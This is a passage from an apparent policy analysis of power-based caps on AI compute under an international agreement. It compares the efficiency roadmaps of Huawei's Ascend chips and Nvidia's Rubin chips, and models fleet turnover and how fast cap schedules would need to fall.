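| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s | N+3 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 2.4 TB/s | N+3 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 PFLOPS | 14 PFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s | probably N+4 |
| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 PFLOPS | 28 PFLOPS | 38.4 TB/s | unknown |

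The entries in the process column come from Epoch AI. Once the 960DT is available, Rubin's lead per chip falls to about 8.8 times in both FP8 and FP4. The 17.5-fold gap would last only a few months if Huawei keeps to its new dates.

The roadmap gives speed, memory and link bandwidth but not power use, so the chips' efficiency has to be inferred. Epoch AI's argument suggests they won't be much more efficient. Huawei originally planned to quadruple performance from the 950 to the 970, and a 20% denser process can supply only a small part of that. The rest has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Doubling the silicon in a chip doubles the work it does but also roughly doubles its power use, so a party under a megawatt cap can run only about half as many chips.

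The Ascend 970 shows what this would mean. It will be about 3.9 times as fast in FP8 as the version of the 950DT in the Atlas 950 cabinet. If N+4's 20% gain in density fully became a gain in efficiency, the 970 would need about 3.3 times as much power. With its share of the cabinet, it would draw about 5 kW at Huawei's rating, or 3 kW if the Atlas 950 cabinet really uses about 58 kW instead of 100. A Rubin GPU draws 3.2 kW and is nearly five times as fast. (Packaging does help a little under a cap. A larger chip spreads the power for CPUs and links over more operations, and links between dies in one package use less energy than links between packages.)

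Epoch AI's explanation isn't certain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* (2025) argued that the 960 is not simply two 950s joined together, because it supports a new number format and its link bandwidth hardly rises. If Huawei has redesigned the arithmetic units to do more with the same number of transistors, efficiency could rise without a new manufacturing process.

Huawei's cabinet plans are weak evidence about the 960's efficiency. The 2025 plan put 15,488 of the 960s in 176 compute cabinets, or 88 chips per cabinet, up from 64 in the Atlas 950. If each 960 drew twice as much power as a 950DT, a cabinet would need about 275 kW. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack already draws 230 kW, so Huawei could have planned for 275 kW, and the cabinet count is consistent with no improvement in efficiency.

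Huawei calls its strategy the Tau Scaling Law, after the time it takes to move and process data. A system can reduce that time by using more chips and faster links without saving any energy.

### What could narrow the gap

Timing favors Huawei for the next year or two. The 960DT is due in early 2027, while Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed to 2028. Rubin Ultra may also improve on Rubin by less than Nvidia first planned. Epoch AI's central estimate is 38 PFLOPS in FP4, only 9% more than Rubin, though it says the figure could be as much as double Rubin's. For most of 2027, Huawei may have a new generation on sale while Nvidia is still selling Rubin. How much this helps under a cap depends on the 960's unpublished power draw.

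Huawei's new optical links should save some power. 中評社's *華為發布新一代AI算力基礎設施*, relaying the news agency Xinhua, explains that near-packaged optics turn electrical signals into light within a few centimeters of the chip's edge. This shortens the signals' path through copper, so sending them takes less power. Huawei (2026) claims that replacing 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 of the new units saves more than 550 kW in the Atlas 960E, a system of up to 4,096 chips.

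That comes to about 134 W per chip. The saving is about 4% if a 960 and its share of the system draw 3.1 kW, twice as much as a 950DT, and 9% if they draw no more than a 950DT. Huawei can make this saving only once, and part of it makes up for Huawei's decision to use optical links where Nvidia uses copper.

The change in FP4 matters more. Huawei's current chips do FP4 about twice as fast as FP8. The 960PR, 970 and 980 will do FP4 about four times as fast as FP8 and support HiF4, Huawei's own 4-bit format. The fourfold speed is plausible because a 4-bit multiplier needs roughly a quarter of the circuitry of an 8-bit one. Tom's Hardware thinks Huawei substantially reworked the chip's low-precision circuits. If so, FP4 compute per watt would double relative to FP8. Rubin does FP4 only twice as fast as FP8, so the FP4 gap would halve, from 9.6 to 4.8, even if the FP8 gap stayed the same.

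There are two reasons for caution. Huawei's 8 PFLOPS figure for the 960PR is for inference and may assume sparsity, as Nvidia's 50 PFLOPS inference figure for Rubin does. If so, the improvement in dense FP4 would vanish. Nvidia could also adopt a fourfold ratio in Feynman.

Better utilization would narrow the gap in useful compute without changing peak efficiency. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026) reports a Huawei simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster in which communication between chips took more than 40% of training time and utilization was often below 30%. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！* (李, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that its UnifiedBus links raise utilization in clusters of this size from 20% to 35%.

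If the claim is true, a large Ascend cluster would train 1.75 times as fast on the same chips. An Nvidia fleet at 40% utilization would then have 1.14 times Ascend's utilization, down from 2 times. But busier chips draw more power, so an operator under a cap on measured power might have to switch some off.

Another of Huawei's claims suggests a smaller gain in utilization. According to NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips*, the Atlas 960 trains models with 10 trillion parameters 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950. If Huawei compared equal numbers of chips, the 960's higher speed accounts for a factor of 2, leaving 15% for better utilization. The 1.75-fold figure could still be right for clusters of 100,000 chips, where communication is a bigger problem, but no independent test has confirmed either claim.

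### LogicFolding

LogicFolding is Huawei's plan to divide a chip's logic between stacked layers, so that some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the chip. Huawei reports that its first phone chip built this way, a 2026 Kirin, uses 41% less power than its predecessor at equal performance. That would mean 1.7 times as much work per watt.

Epoch AI adds that the new chip ran at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts in this comparison, and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. Switching power is proportional to clock speed and to the square of voltage, so those settings alone would cut it by 39%. The fold evidently let the new chip match the old one's performance at the lower settings. AI chips may gain less, because current processors already run at roughly 0.7 volts, according to Ho and colleagues, which leaves less room to lower the voltage.

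The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Until then Huawei will use the technique only in phones, where it is much easier. Heat is harder to remove from stacked layers, and a phone chip produces perhaps 10 W of it, compared with hundreds of watts for an Ascend.

Defects are also a much bigger problem on large chips. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Kirin dies, which are 137 mm², work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and only about 1% of stacked pairs. At 400 mm², the size Huawei uses in the 950, about 35% of dies and 12% of stacked pairs would work. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid many bad pairs, but bonding also destroys some chips.

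Even if Huawei solves these problems on time, few folded Ascends would be running by the end of 2030. Huawei's target for 2031 is a density equal to that of a 1.4-nanometer process. Epoch AI expects a folded chip of that density to remain less power-efficient than a single-layer chip made on a real 1.4-nanometer process.

### Export controls

A change in US export controls could alter the gap between the US and China faster than any Ascend chip. Suppose China could run Rubin on a quarter of its megawatts and Atlas 950 cabinets on the rest, while the United States ran only Rubin. Even with no improvement in the efficiency of Ascend chips, the US lead would fall from 9.4 to 3.0 times in FP8 and from 4.0 to 2.3 times in BF16.

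NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that chip export controls would probably be high on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month.

Selling lithography machines to China would have a slower effect, because SMIC would need years to develop a process around them. Epoch AI finds that China can still import most of the tools for bonding two layers of logic, including the wafer bonders. If the United States and its allies tightened controls to cover those tools, LogicFolding might not reach Ascend until after 2030.

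### Three paths to 2030

The scenarios below start in 2026, when 100 MW of each side's newest hardware provides 550 EFLOPS in FP8 with Rubin and 59 with the Atlas 950. They treat each year's newest system as if it were the whole fleet.

| FP8 on 100 MW | 2026 | 2030, widening | 2030, constant | 2030, narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's growth per year | – | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Ascend's growth per year | – | 10% | 25% | 40% |
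| Nvidia | 550 EFLOPS | 1,830 EFLOPS | 1,340 EFLOPS | 960 EFLOPS |
| Ascend | 59 EFLOPS | 86 EFLOPS | 144 EFLOPS | 226 EFLOPS |
| Ratio | 9.4 | 21 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| Difference | 491 EFLOPS | 1,740 EFLOPS | 1,200 EFLOPS | 740 EFLOPS |
| Ascend matches today's Rubin | – | 2050 | 2036 | 2033 |

In the widening scenario, Nvidia's efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic keeps improving at the upper end of its recent pace. Ascend's improves by 10% a year, the rate N+4 would give if its whole 20% density gain turned into an efficiency gain over two years. In the constant scenario, both sides improve at about the slowest long-run trend for AI chips.

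In the narrowing scenario, Nvidia's efficiency improves at about half its recent pace. That could happen if Rubin Ultra arrives two years after Rubin and is only 30% more efficient, the low end of the range implied by Nvidia's roadmap. The 40% rate for Ascend assumes that the Ascend 980 reaches 7.2 PFLOPS on schedule and draws no more power than a Rubin Ultra chip (about 4.2 kW), counting each chip's share of its cabinet or rack. On those assumptions, Ascend's efficiency would rise slightly more than 40% a year until 2029.

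The difference in EFLOPS grows in all three cases, even where the ratio falls by more than half.

A ratio of 21 probably requires Huawei to miss its targets. At 10% growth from today's rated efficiency, an Ascend 980 running at 7.2 PFLOPS would need about 9 kW, more than twice Rubin Ultra's share. Huawei would find it very hard to deliver that much power and remove the heat, so it might ship a slower chip or find efficiency gains that this scenario leaves out.

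Alternatively, the Atlas 950 may already use much less than its rated power. If it uses 58 kW per cabinet, today's ratio would be 5.4, and an Ascend 980 would need about 5 kW at 10% growth, which is more believable. The widening scenario would then end at a ratio of about 12. Metering one Atlas 950 cabinet would therefore improve both today's estimate and the 2030 forecast.

For FP8, an outcome between the constant and widening cases looks most likely. Huawei's next chip uses the same process as its current one, and LogicFolding, Huawei's clearest source of new efficiency, comes only at the end of the period. Nvidia gets a new process and stacked logic in 2028. But chips improve in steps, so the ratio could dip in 2027 when the 960 arrives and jump in 2028 with Feynman. A negotiator who measured it only in 2027 might mistake the dip for a lasting trend.

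The outlook is different in other number formats. Nvidia's BF16 efficiency rose by only 5% to 12% a year from the H100 to Rubin. If that continued and Ascend improved by 10% a year, the BF16 ratio would change little, from 4.0 to between 3.3 and 4.3 by 2030. Huawei has the best chance of narrowing the gap in FP4, provided that its fourfold speed is real and Nvidia doesn't copy it. Under equal megawatt caps, Nvidia's lead could therefore grow for training in FP8 but shrink for serving users in FP4.

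## How quickly would a capped fleet take up more efficient chips?

A megawatt cap loosens only as fast as the party under it replaces its installed chips. If a party re-equips a fifth of its power each year while the best new chips improve by 40% a year, its fleet's average efficiency settles at slightly under half that of the best new chips. From then on, its compute also grows by 40% a year. A binding cap would give the party a reason to replace chips sooner. But a cap of several gigawatts would not bind a fleet of Huawei's Ascend chips at first, because Huawei can't yet make enough of them to use that much power.

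### A model of fleet turnover

Suppose that a party always uses its full cap and re-equips a share d of that power each year with the best chips on sale. The performance per watt of those chips, the frontier efficiency, grows at a rate g. The efficiency of the whole fleet is then a weighted average of what the party kept and what it bought:

fleet this year = (1 − d) × fleet last year + d × frontier this year

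Let r be the fleet's efficiency as a fraction of the frontier. Dividing the equation by this year's frontier, which is 1 + g times last year's, gives:

r this year = r last year × (1 − d) ÷ (1 + g) + d

The fraction stops changing when r is the same in both years, which happens at:

r = d(1 + g) ÷ (g + d)

| Power re-equipped each year | Frontier grows 10% a year | 25% a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
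| 20% | 73% | 56% | 47% |
| 33% | 85% | 71% | 64% |
| 50% | 92% | 83% | 78% |

Once r has settled, the fleet improves at the same rate as the frontier, whatever the value of d. Slow replacement therefore lowers the level of compute but not its long-run growth rate, which falls to zero only if a party stops upgrading altogether. At 40% growth, a party that re-equips 20% of its power each year has 40% less compute than one that re-equips 50%, and stays about a year and a half behind. Both parties double their compute about every two years.

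Slow replacement matters more in the first few years if the fleet is young when the cap begins. The next table starts with a fleet of only the newest chips and sets its initial compute to 1.

| Years after the cap | Frontier efficiency | Compute, 20% re-equipped a year | Compute, 50% re-equipped a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
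| 4 | 3.84 | 2.01 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 5.38 | 2.68 | 4.19 |

If operators replace 20% of the fleet each year, compute grows by 8% in the first year and 33% in the fifth. Under an agreement that lasted only two years, the cap would therefore loosen much less than one would expect from chip specifications.

Fleets in 2026 are quite young. Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If efficiency gains accounted for a factor of 1.4, power grew by a factor of 1.86. Ignoring retirements, chips less than a year old would then provide 62% of the compute but use only 46% of the power, so the fleet's average efficiency would be about 75% of the frontier. If such a fleet were capped and 20% of it were replaced each year, its compute would grow by about 17% in the first year and 25% in the second.

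The formula assumes that the party removes a cross-section of its fleet each year, but a sensible operator would remove the oldest chips first. At 40% growth, if the operator keeps every chip for exactly five years, the fleet averages 57% of frontier efficiency instead of 47%. If it keeps them for two years, the average is 86% instead of 78%. The fleet's efficiency grows at the same rate under either removal method.

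### How long chips stay in service

Wear sets a minimum for d. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) reports an estimate by David Bader, a professor of data science, that about 9% of GPUs fail each year, compared with 5% of ordinary processors. Suppose the efficiency of the newest chips grew 40% a year, and a party replaced only its failed chips, always with the newest ones. Its fleet's efficiency would settle at 26% of that of the newest chips, but its compute would still end up growing 40% a year.

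The failure rate may be lower than that. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites an anonymous online account of an academic GPU cluster that lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, or under 4% a year. He also reports that the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, the generation before the H100. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. Nvidia's finance chief says that GPUs Nvidia shipped six years ago are still running, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Most of these claims come from companies that benefit if customers and investors believe that chips last.

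A chip can also become uneconomic while it still works. DeStefano, another expert quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?*, thinks AI chips work for five to ten years but stay economic for only three to five. Bader thinks they can be used for training for 18 to 24 months and then for serving users for another five years. If he is right, operators move chips to easier work long before retiring them, and the chips keep using power until they are removed.

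Depreciation periods, the years over which companies spread the cost of equipment in their accounts, give another indication. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected the periods for servers from the latest annual reports:

| Company | Years |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 5–6 |
| Meta | 5–5.5 |
| Alphabet | generally 6 |
| Microsoft | 2–6 |
| CoreWeave | 6 |

None of these companies reports GPUs separately. A life of five to six years would mean a d of 17% to 20%.

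Companies disagree on whether to lengthen or shorten depreciation periods. Amazon (2026) lengthened the useful life of its servers from five to six years in 2024, then cut it back to five for some of them in 2025. It attributed the cut to the pace of AI development, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, and the change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. Meta lengthened its period to 5.5 years the day Amazon's cut took effect. The investor Michael Burry argues that the real replacement cycle is two to three years, according to National Law Review, while Nvidia says its customers' experience supports four to six. SiliconANGLE expects accounting lives to shrink only from six years to about five, because older training chips can move to other work.

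If Burry were right about replacement, d would be 33% to 50%. But a chip's accounting life is not the same as its time in service. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a chip can be economically obsolete while still running, and that fast replacement doesn't prove that old chips have lost their value. An operator that can always get more power has little reason to remove a working chip, so turnover in today's uncapped fleets may well be slower than the accounts imply.

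### Why a binding cap speeds up replacement

A binding cap changes this calculation because an old chip uses power that a better chip could use. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes the same choice in data centers short of power, where an operator can keep its old chips or replace them with new ones that earn several times as much revenue per kilowatt. Power is already scarce enough to affect how companies judge chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total cost of ownership.

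A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000. Each chip draws about 2 kW, including its share of the site's other power use, so a new chip costs about $20,000 per kilowatt. Suppose electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $700 per kilowatt a year. Suppose also that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and the price of compute falls to match. New chips would then always earn the same per kilowatt, while each existing chip would earn 29% less every year.

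Without a cap, competition lowers the price of compute until new chips only just pay for themselves. An operator keeps each chip until its revenue no longer covers its electricity, which takes about 7.7 years on these assumptions. If a cap makes compute scarce enough to double its price, the most profitable replacement age falls to 3.8 years. At that age, a chip still earns about $5,100 per kilowatt a year, seven times the cost of its electricity. But a new chip would earn about as much on average after covering its purchase price, so keeping the old one longer would earn less from the same power.

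In the turnover model, shortening the replacement age from 7.7 to 3.8 years raises d from 13% to 26% and the fleet's efficiency from 34% to 56% of the frontier. The capped party recovers some of the compute it lost to the cap, but has to buy twice as many chips per megawatt. These figures ignore interest, buildings and networking, and the doubled price is only an example. A tighter cap would raise the price and shorten the chips' lives further.

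Others have recommended fast replacement even when power isn't capped. *CEO-DC* (2025), a study of how to cut carbon emissions from data centers, cites advice by Li and colleagues to replace GPUs every two years, because GPUs' energy efficiency in serving users doubles about every three years. Replacement every two years would be a d of 50%.

Cost and construction work would slow some parties' upgrades. At $20,000 per kilowatt, re-equipping half of a 5 GW fleet each year would cost $50 billion, slightly more than the $45.2 billion Microsoft invested in one quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. Rajgopal notes that new chips can need different buildings, power supplies and cooling, and an air-cooled site would need new plumbing before it could house Nvidia's liquid-cooled Rubin racks. Buildings can also outlast many chips. Microsoft has just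 extended the accounting life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, long enough for five generations of five-year servers.

Early retirement also leaves the party with working chips that it has no permitted power to run. In an earlier price collapse that Princeton CITP describes, used equipment became so cheap that it reached people who couldn't afford new equipment. Countries outside the agreement could buy chips retired under a cap, and small sites could use them too. Fortune (2025) reports on "distributed AI", which pools unused chips in homes, offices and cryptocurrency servers, and most of those places would fall below any practical inspection threshold. A cap could therefore speed up the spread of older chips to places where nobody meters them, unless the agreement also required parties to destroy or register the chips they removed.

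### Gains that need no new generation

A party can also get more compute from its megawatts by running its chips and buildings differently. NVIDIA claims that its software lets a 500 MW site hold up to 30% more GPUs by running them at Max-Q, the setting with the highest performance per watt. The software continuously adjusts power, cooling and workloads, so the operator can keep less capacity in reserve for peaks.

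If a site makes room for 30% more GPUs under its power cap by slowing all of them down, its compute rises by less than 30%. Each GPU then gets 77% of its former power. When a chip's voltage falls in step with its clock speed, its switching power falls with the cube of the speed, so each chip would run at about 92% of its former speed. The site's total compute would rise by about 19%. The gain would be smaller if the memory and network links couldn't reduce their power to the same extent, and larger if some of the new GPUs used power previously held in reserve.

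Nvidia's count of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 MW probably already includes most of this gain, since it is 29% higher than the 31,000 that fit at the higher power setting. Adding another 30% to the 40,000 would count the same improvement twice.

Running chips slowly makes room for more of them if the agreement caps the power read at the site's meter, but not if it caps the chips' total rated power.

Better cooling gives a smaller gain. NVIDIA puts PUE at about 1.25 for Blackwell systems, which use air for around 20% of their cooling, and at 1.1 for Rubin systems, which use only liquid. Lowering PUE from 1.25 to 1.1 gives the computing equipment 91 MW instead of 80 MW out of every 100 MW entering the site, a gain of 14%. Sites that already run at a PUE of 1.14, like those modeled in *AI Sovereignty*, would gain only about 4%.

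Running chips more slowly and cooling them better would together raise compute by about 35%, less than one year's growth at 40%. NVIDIA also claims that very large sites can lose up to 40% of their power before it reaches computing equipment. Even if a site recovered all of that 40%, it would get only a one-time increase in compute of two-thirds.

Software gains can be larger. ServerNews reports that Microsoft claims to have raised throughput on work related to its AI assistant Copilot by more than 50% in one quarter. Microsoft was improving hardware, software and models at the same time, so that figure doesn't isolate the gain on unchanged chips.

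### When the cap binds

A cap restrains a party only if it has more chips than it is allowed to power:

compute = compute per chip × the smaller of (chips available) and (cap ÷ power per chip)

Suppose the United States and China each accept a cap of 5 GW, about five times the power of the largest AI site in late 2026. That would be tight for the United States. Microsoft's data centers alone have an estimated capacity of 12 GW, though they are used for much besides AI.

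The next table uses Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026, Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kW of site power per Rubin GPU, and a figure of about 1.6 kW per Ascend chip based on the Atlas 950's rating.

| | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Compute of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 0.88 million |
| Power needed to run them | 15 GW | 2.3 GW |
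| Chips that 5 GW can run | 2.0 million | 3.2 million |
| Output needed to fill 5 GW | 34% of a year's | 213% of a year's |

Nvidia would need four months of production to fill the cap, while Huawei would need more than two years. The result doesn't depend much on the exact power figures. At 3.2 kW per GPU, Nvidia would need about three months. If an Atlas 950 cabinet draws 58 kW instead of 100, Huawei would need 3.7 years. In practice, each company's output goes to many customers in several countries, so both would take longer.

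Now suppose that each side could buy its supplier's whole output for 2026. Without a cap, the Nvidia side would have 23 million H100-equivalents and the Ascend side 0.88 million, a ratio of 26. With the cap, the Nvidia side could run only 2.0 million average chips, or 7.8 million H100-equivalents. The Ascend side would still run everything it had, and the ratio would fall to 9. A 5 GW cap would take two-thirds of the Nvidia side's new compute and none of the Ascend side's. (China also owns Nvidia chips, so the cap would bind the country somewhat sooner than it binds an all-Ascend fleet.)

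The Nvidia side then regains its compute as chips become more efficient. To return to 23 million H100-equivalents on 5 GW, it needs chips about three times as efficient as Nvidia's average 2026 chip. If efficiency grows 40% a year, the most efficient chips available take a little over three years to improve that much. A fleet that starts out new takes about four years if the party replaces the chips on half of its power each year, and a little over five if it replaces those on a fifth. Part of the gain doesn't require a new generation of chips, because Epoch AI's output figure is mostly a mix of Rubin and the older B300, and 5 GW of Rubin alone would supply 14 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

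The Ascend side gains nothing from erosion while it is below the cap. More efficient chips would only leave it with more spare megawatts. Its compute grows when Huawei makes more or faster chips, which would happen without the agreement too. It also has no reason to retire old chips early, because they aren't using power that new ones need.

On the Nvidia side, a party that only got back to 23 million H100-equivalents would still have far less compute than it would without the cap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to approach 100 million by 2028. More efficient chips would restore the compute that the cap took away in 2026, but not the growth that more power would have allowed.

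How long the cap stays loose for Ascend depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half are 950PRs, which don't use HBM. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM, and the remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Huawei's output will then depend on how much HBM Chinese factories can make and smugglers can bring in.

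All the Ascend chips made in 2025 and 2026 together would draw roughly 3 to 3.5 GW at rated power. At the 2026 production rate, an all-Ascend fleet would reach 5 GW before the end of 2027. It could take longer if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs short. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is projected to go from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM.

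By 2030, a 5 GW cap that was loose for China when it signed could be tight, and Chinese operators would then have the same reason as American ones to replace old chips early. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Epoch AI roughly estimates 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents for Huawei in 2030. Even if Huawei's Ascend chips became 40% more efficient each year from 2026, running 12 million H100-equivalents would take about 8 GW.

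Operators of Huawei's Ascend chips would find it harder to re-equip a capped fleet than operators of Nvidia's. At 2026 production levels, replacing the chips in a fifth of a 5 GW fleet each year would take 43% of Huawei's output but only 7% of Nvidia's. Replacing half would take slightly more than all of Huawei's output and 17% of Nvidia's. If both companies' chips became 25% more efficient each year, and the Nvidia fleet replaced half its capacity annually while the Ascend fleet replaced a fifth, the Nvidia fleet's average efficiency would settle at 83% of that of its newest chips, and the Ascend fleet's at 56%. A 9.4-fold gap in FP8 efficiency between their newest systems would then become a 14-fold gap between the fleets.

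## How fast would a cap have to fall to cancel the gain?

If chips do 40% more work per watt each year, a megawatt cap has to fall by about 29% a year to hold compute constant. A 1 GW cap would fall to 186 MW after five years. If every party accepted the same percentage cuts, their total compute could stop growing, but a party whose chips improved faster would still pull further ahead. Holding AI capability constant would take much steeper cuts, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

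### The offsetting cut

The compute that a cap allows is proportional to the cap multiplied by performance per watt. If performance per watt grows at a rate g, it is 1 + g times as high after a year. Compute stays the same only if the cap shrinks by the same factor:

yearly cut = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g)

| Growth in performance per watt | Yearly cut | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
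| 10% | 9% | 1,000 MW | 909 | 826 | 751 | 683 | 621 |
| 34% | 25% | 1,000 MW | 746 | 557 | 416 | 310 | 231 |
| 40% | 29% | 1,000 MW | 714 | 510 | 364 | 260 | 186 |
| 100% | 50% | 1,000 MW | 500 | 250 | 125 | 63 | 31 |

Pilz and colleagues measured the 34% rate for whole supercomputers, and the 40% is Epoch AI's rate for leading chips. Nvidia's recent efficiency gains in BF16 were close to 10% a year. The 100% row is a fast case, such as a year in which a party moves all its training from FP8 to FP4.

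The annual percentage cut needed to cancel the gain is always smaller than the growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency grew 40% a year and the cap fell 40% a year, compute would shrink by 16% a year, to 42% of its starting level after five years.

These schedules would lower the cap while the power needs of AI supercomputers are rising quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and projected that the largest would need 9 GW in 2030. A 1 GW cap that took effect in 2026 and fell by 29% a year would be 260 MW in 2030. That would have to cover all of a party's sites, yet it is less than xAI's Colossus alone needed in March 2025.

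More frequent cuts would keep compute from rising as far between them. If efficiency grows 40% a year and the cap is cut once a year, compute could rise by up to 40% before the next cut brings it back down. Cuts of 8% every quarter compound to the same 29% a year but would limit the rise to about 9%.

In principle, the cuts could end when chips stop improving. The estimated physical ceiling for ordinary chips is 130 to 170 times Rubin's BF16 efficiency. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach that ceiling in about 15 years, and by then a 1 GW cap would have fallen to between 6 and 8 MW.

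### What a wrong forecast costs

A schedule fixed in advance depends on a forecast of g. If the forecast is wrong, the error compounds:

compute after t years = starting compute × ((1 + true growth) ÷ (1 + assumed growth))^t

The next table applies this to a schedule that assumes 40% growth, and so cuts the cap by 29% a year.

| True growth | Compute after 3 years | Compute after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
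| 20% | 63% | 46% |
| 30% | 80% | 69% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 123% | 141% |
| 60% | 149% | 195% |

If the true rate is 60%, compute almost doubles in five years even though every party makes every cut on time. If it is 20%, the parties lose more than half their compute. None of them agreed to that, and some might leave the agreement over it.

Pilz and colleagues' 34% estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 43%. If the cap follows a schedule set for 34% and the true rate is within that interval, compute after five years could be anywhere from 71% to 138% of its starting level.

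The choice of number format could cause a larger error. From the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia's performance per watt rose by 28% to 36% a year in 8-bit arithmetic but only 5% to 12% a year in BF16. If both trends continued under a schedule set to offset gains of 34% a year, a developer training in FP8 would keep 80% to 108% of its compute after five years, while one that still needed BF16 would keep only 30% to 41%. The schedule would give developers another strong reason to move to lower precision.

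A smooth schedule also fits badly with chips that improve in steps. If efficiency doubles all at once every two years, the matching cut is again about 29% a year. A party that always upgraded to the newest chips on release would see its compute fall by half over two years, then double when the next generation came out. Real fleets replace chips gradually, which smooths out these swings, but a party could still reasonably object to the last cut before a new generation.

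### Reviews and indexed caps

Negotiators could correct a schedule at regular reviews. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which limits compute rather than megawatts, provides for review conferences every three years. If efficiency grew 60% a year instead of the forecast 40%, compute would be 49% too high by the first such review. To return it to the original level within a year, the parties would have to cut the cap by 58% that year, and by 37.5% every year after.

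They might not agree to do that. The draft gives the United States and China each a veto over lasting changes to its limits. The director of its technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries accept it. If the same rules applied to a megawatt cap, a party that was gaining from a loose schedule could block the correction. The default when the parties fail to agree would therefore matter a great deal, because a party that wants more compute needs the other's consent if the cap keeps falling by default, while a party that wants a cut needs it if the cap stays where it is.

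An indexed cap replaces the forecast with a measurement:

cap = target compute ÷ measured performance per watt

Indexing requires knowing which chips are installed, so it loses the main convenience of a limit in watts, but it stops errors from compounding. Suppose the index always comes out a year late and negotiators assume 40% growth over the missing year. If the true rate is 60%, compute will stay 14% above the target. Under the fixed schedule, it would be 14% above after one year and 95% above after five.

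The index could track the efficiency of each party's own fleet or of the best chip on sale. If it tracks the fleet, a party that replaces its chips with ones twice as efficient has its megawatt cap halved. The party saves electricity but gains no compute, so the cap works much like a limit in FLOP/s. An index based on the best chip is simpler to calculate, but it lowers the cap too much for a party that replaces its chips slowly.

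Each party would also want its chips to look inefficient, since a lower figure for performance per watt would mean a higher cap. If inspectors relied on the Atlas 950 cabinet's rating of 100 kW and it actually drew 58 kW, the index would allow 72% more compute than they intended. Inspectors would have to meter the cabinets under a standard workload and have a rule for number formats. For training runs, Scher and colleagues suggest counting operations both in the format used and as their 16-bit equivalent, then taking the higher figure.

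### Equal cuts leave the ratio unchanged

The megawatts cancel out of the ratio between two parties with equal caps, and the same happens to any common schedule of cuts, even if the caps start out unequal. Suppose that parties A and B start with caps P_A and P_B, that each cap falls to the same fraction s(t) of its starting value after t years, and that E is each party's useful compute per megawatt. Then:

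ratio of A to B = (P_A × s(t) × E_A(t)) ÷ (P_B × s(t) × E_B(t)) = (P_A ÷ P_B) × (E_A(t) ÷ E_B(t))

The size and timing of the cuts don't affect the ratio between the two parties' compute, as long as both follow the same schedule, even if they change it halfway. Negotiators can choose a schedule that stops total compute from growing, but no common schedule can stop the ratio from growing if one party's chips improve faster.

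If A's efficiency grows by 40% a year and B's by 15%, a common cut of 29% a year holds A's compute constant. B's compute shrinks by 18% a year, because it changes by a factor of 1.15 ÷ 1.40.

| Years | Compute of A | Compute of B | Ratio, starting from 1 | Ratio, starting from 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 1.5 | 13.9 |
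| 3 | 100% | 55% | 1.8 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 100% | 46% | 2.2 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 100% | 37% | 2.7 | 25.1 |

The last column starts from today's FP8 gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's newest systems. The growth rates are only illustrative, but if B were the side using Huawei's Ascend chips, it would lose nearly two-thirds of its compute under an agreement that treated both sides identically. A smaller cut of 13% a year would hold B's compute constant, but A's would grow by 22% a year.

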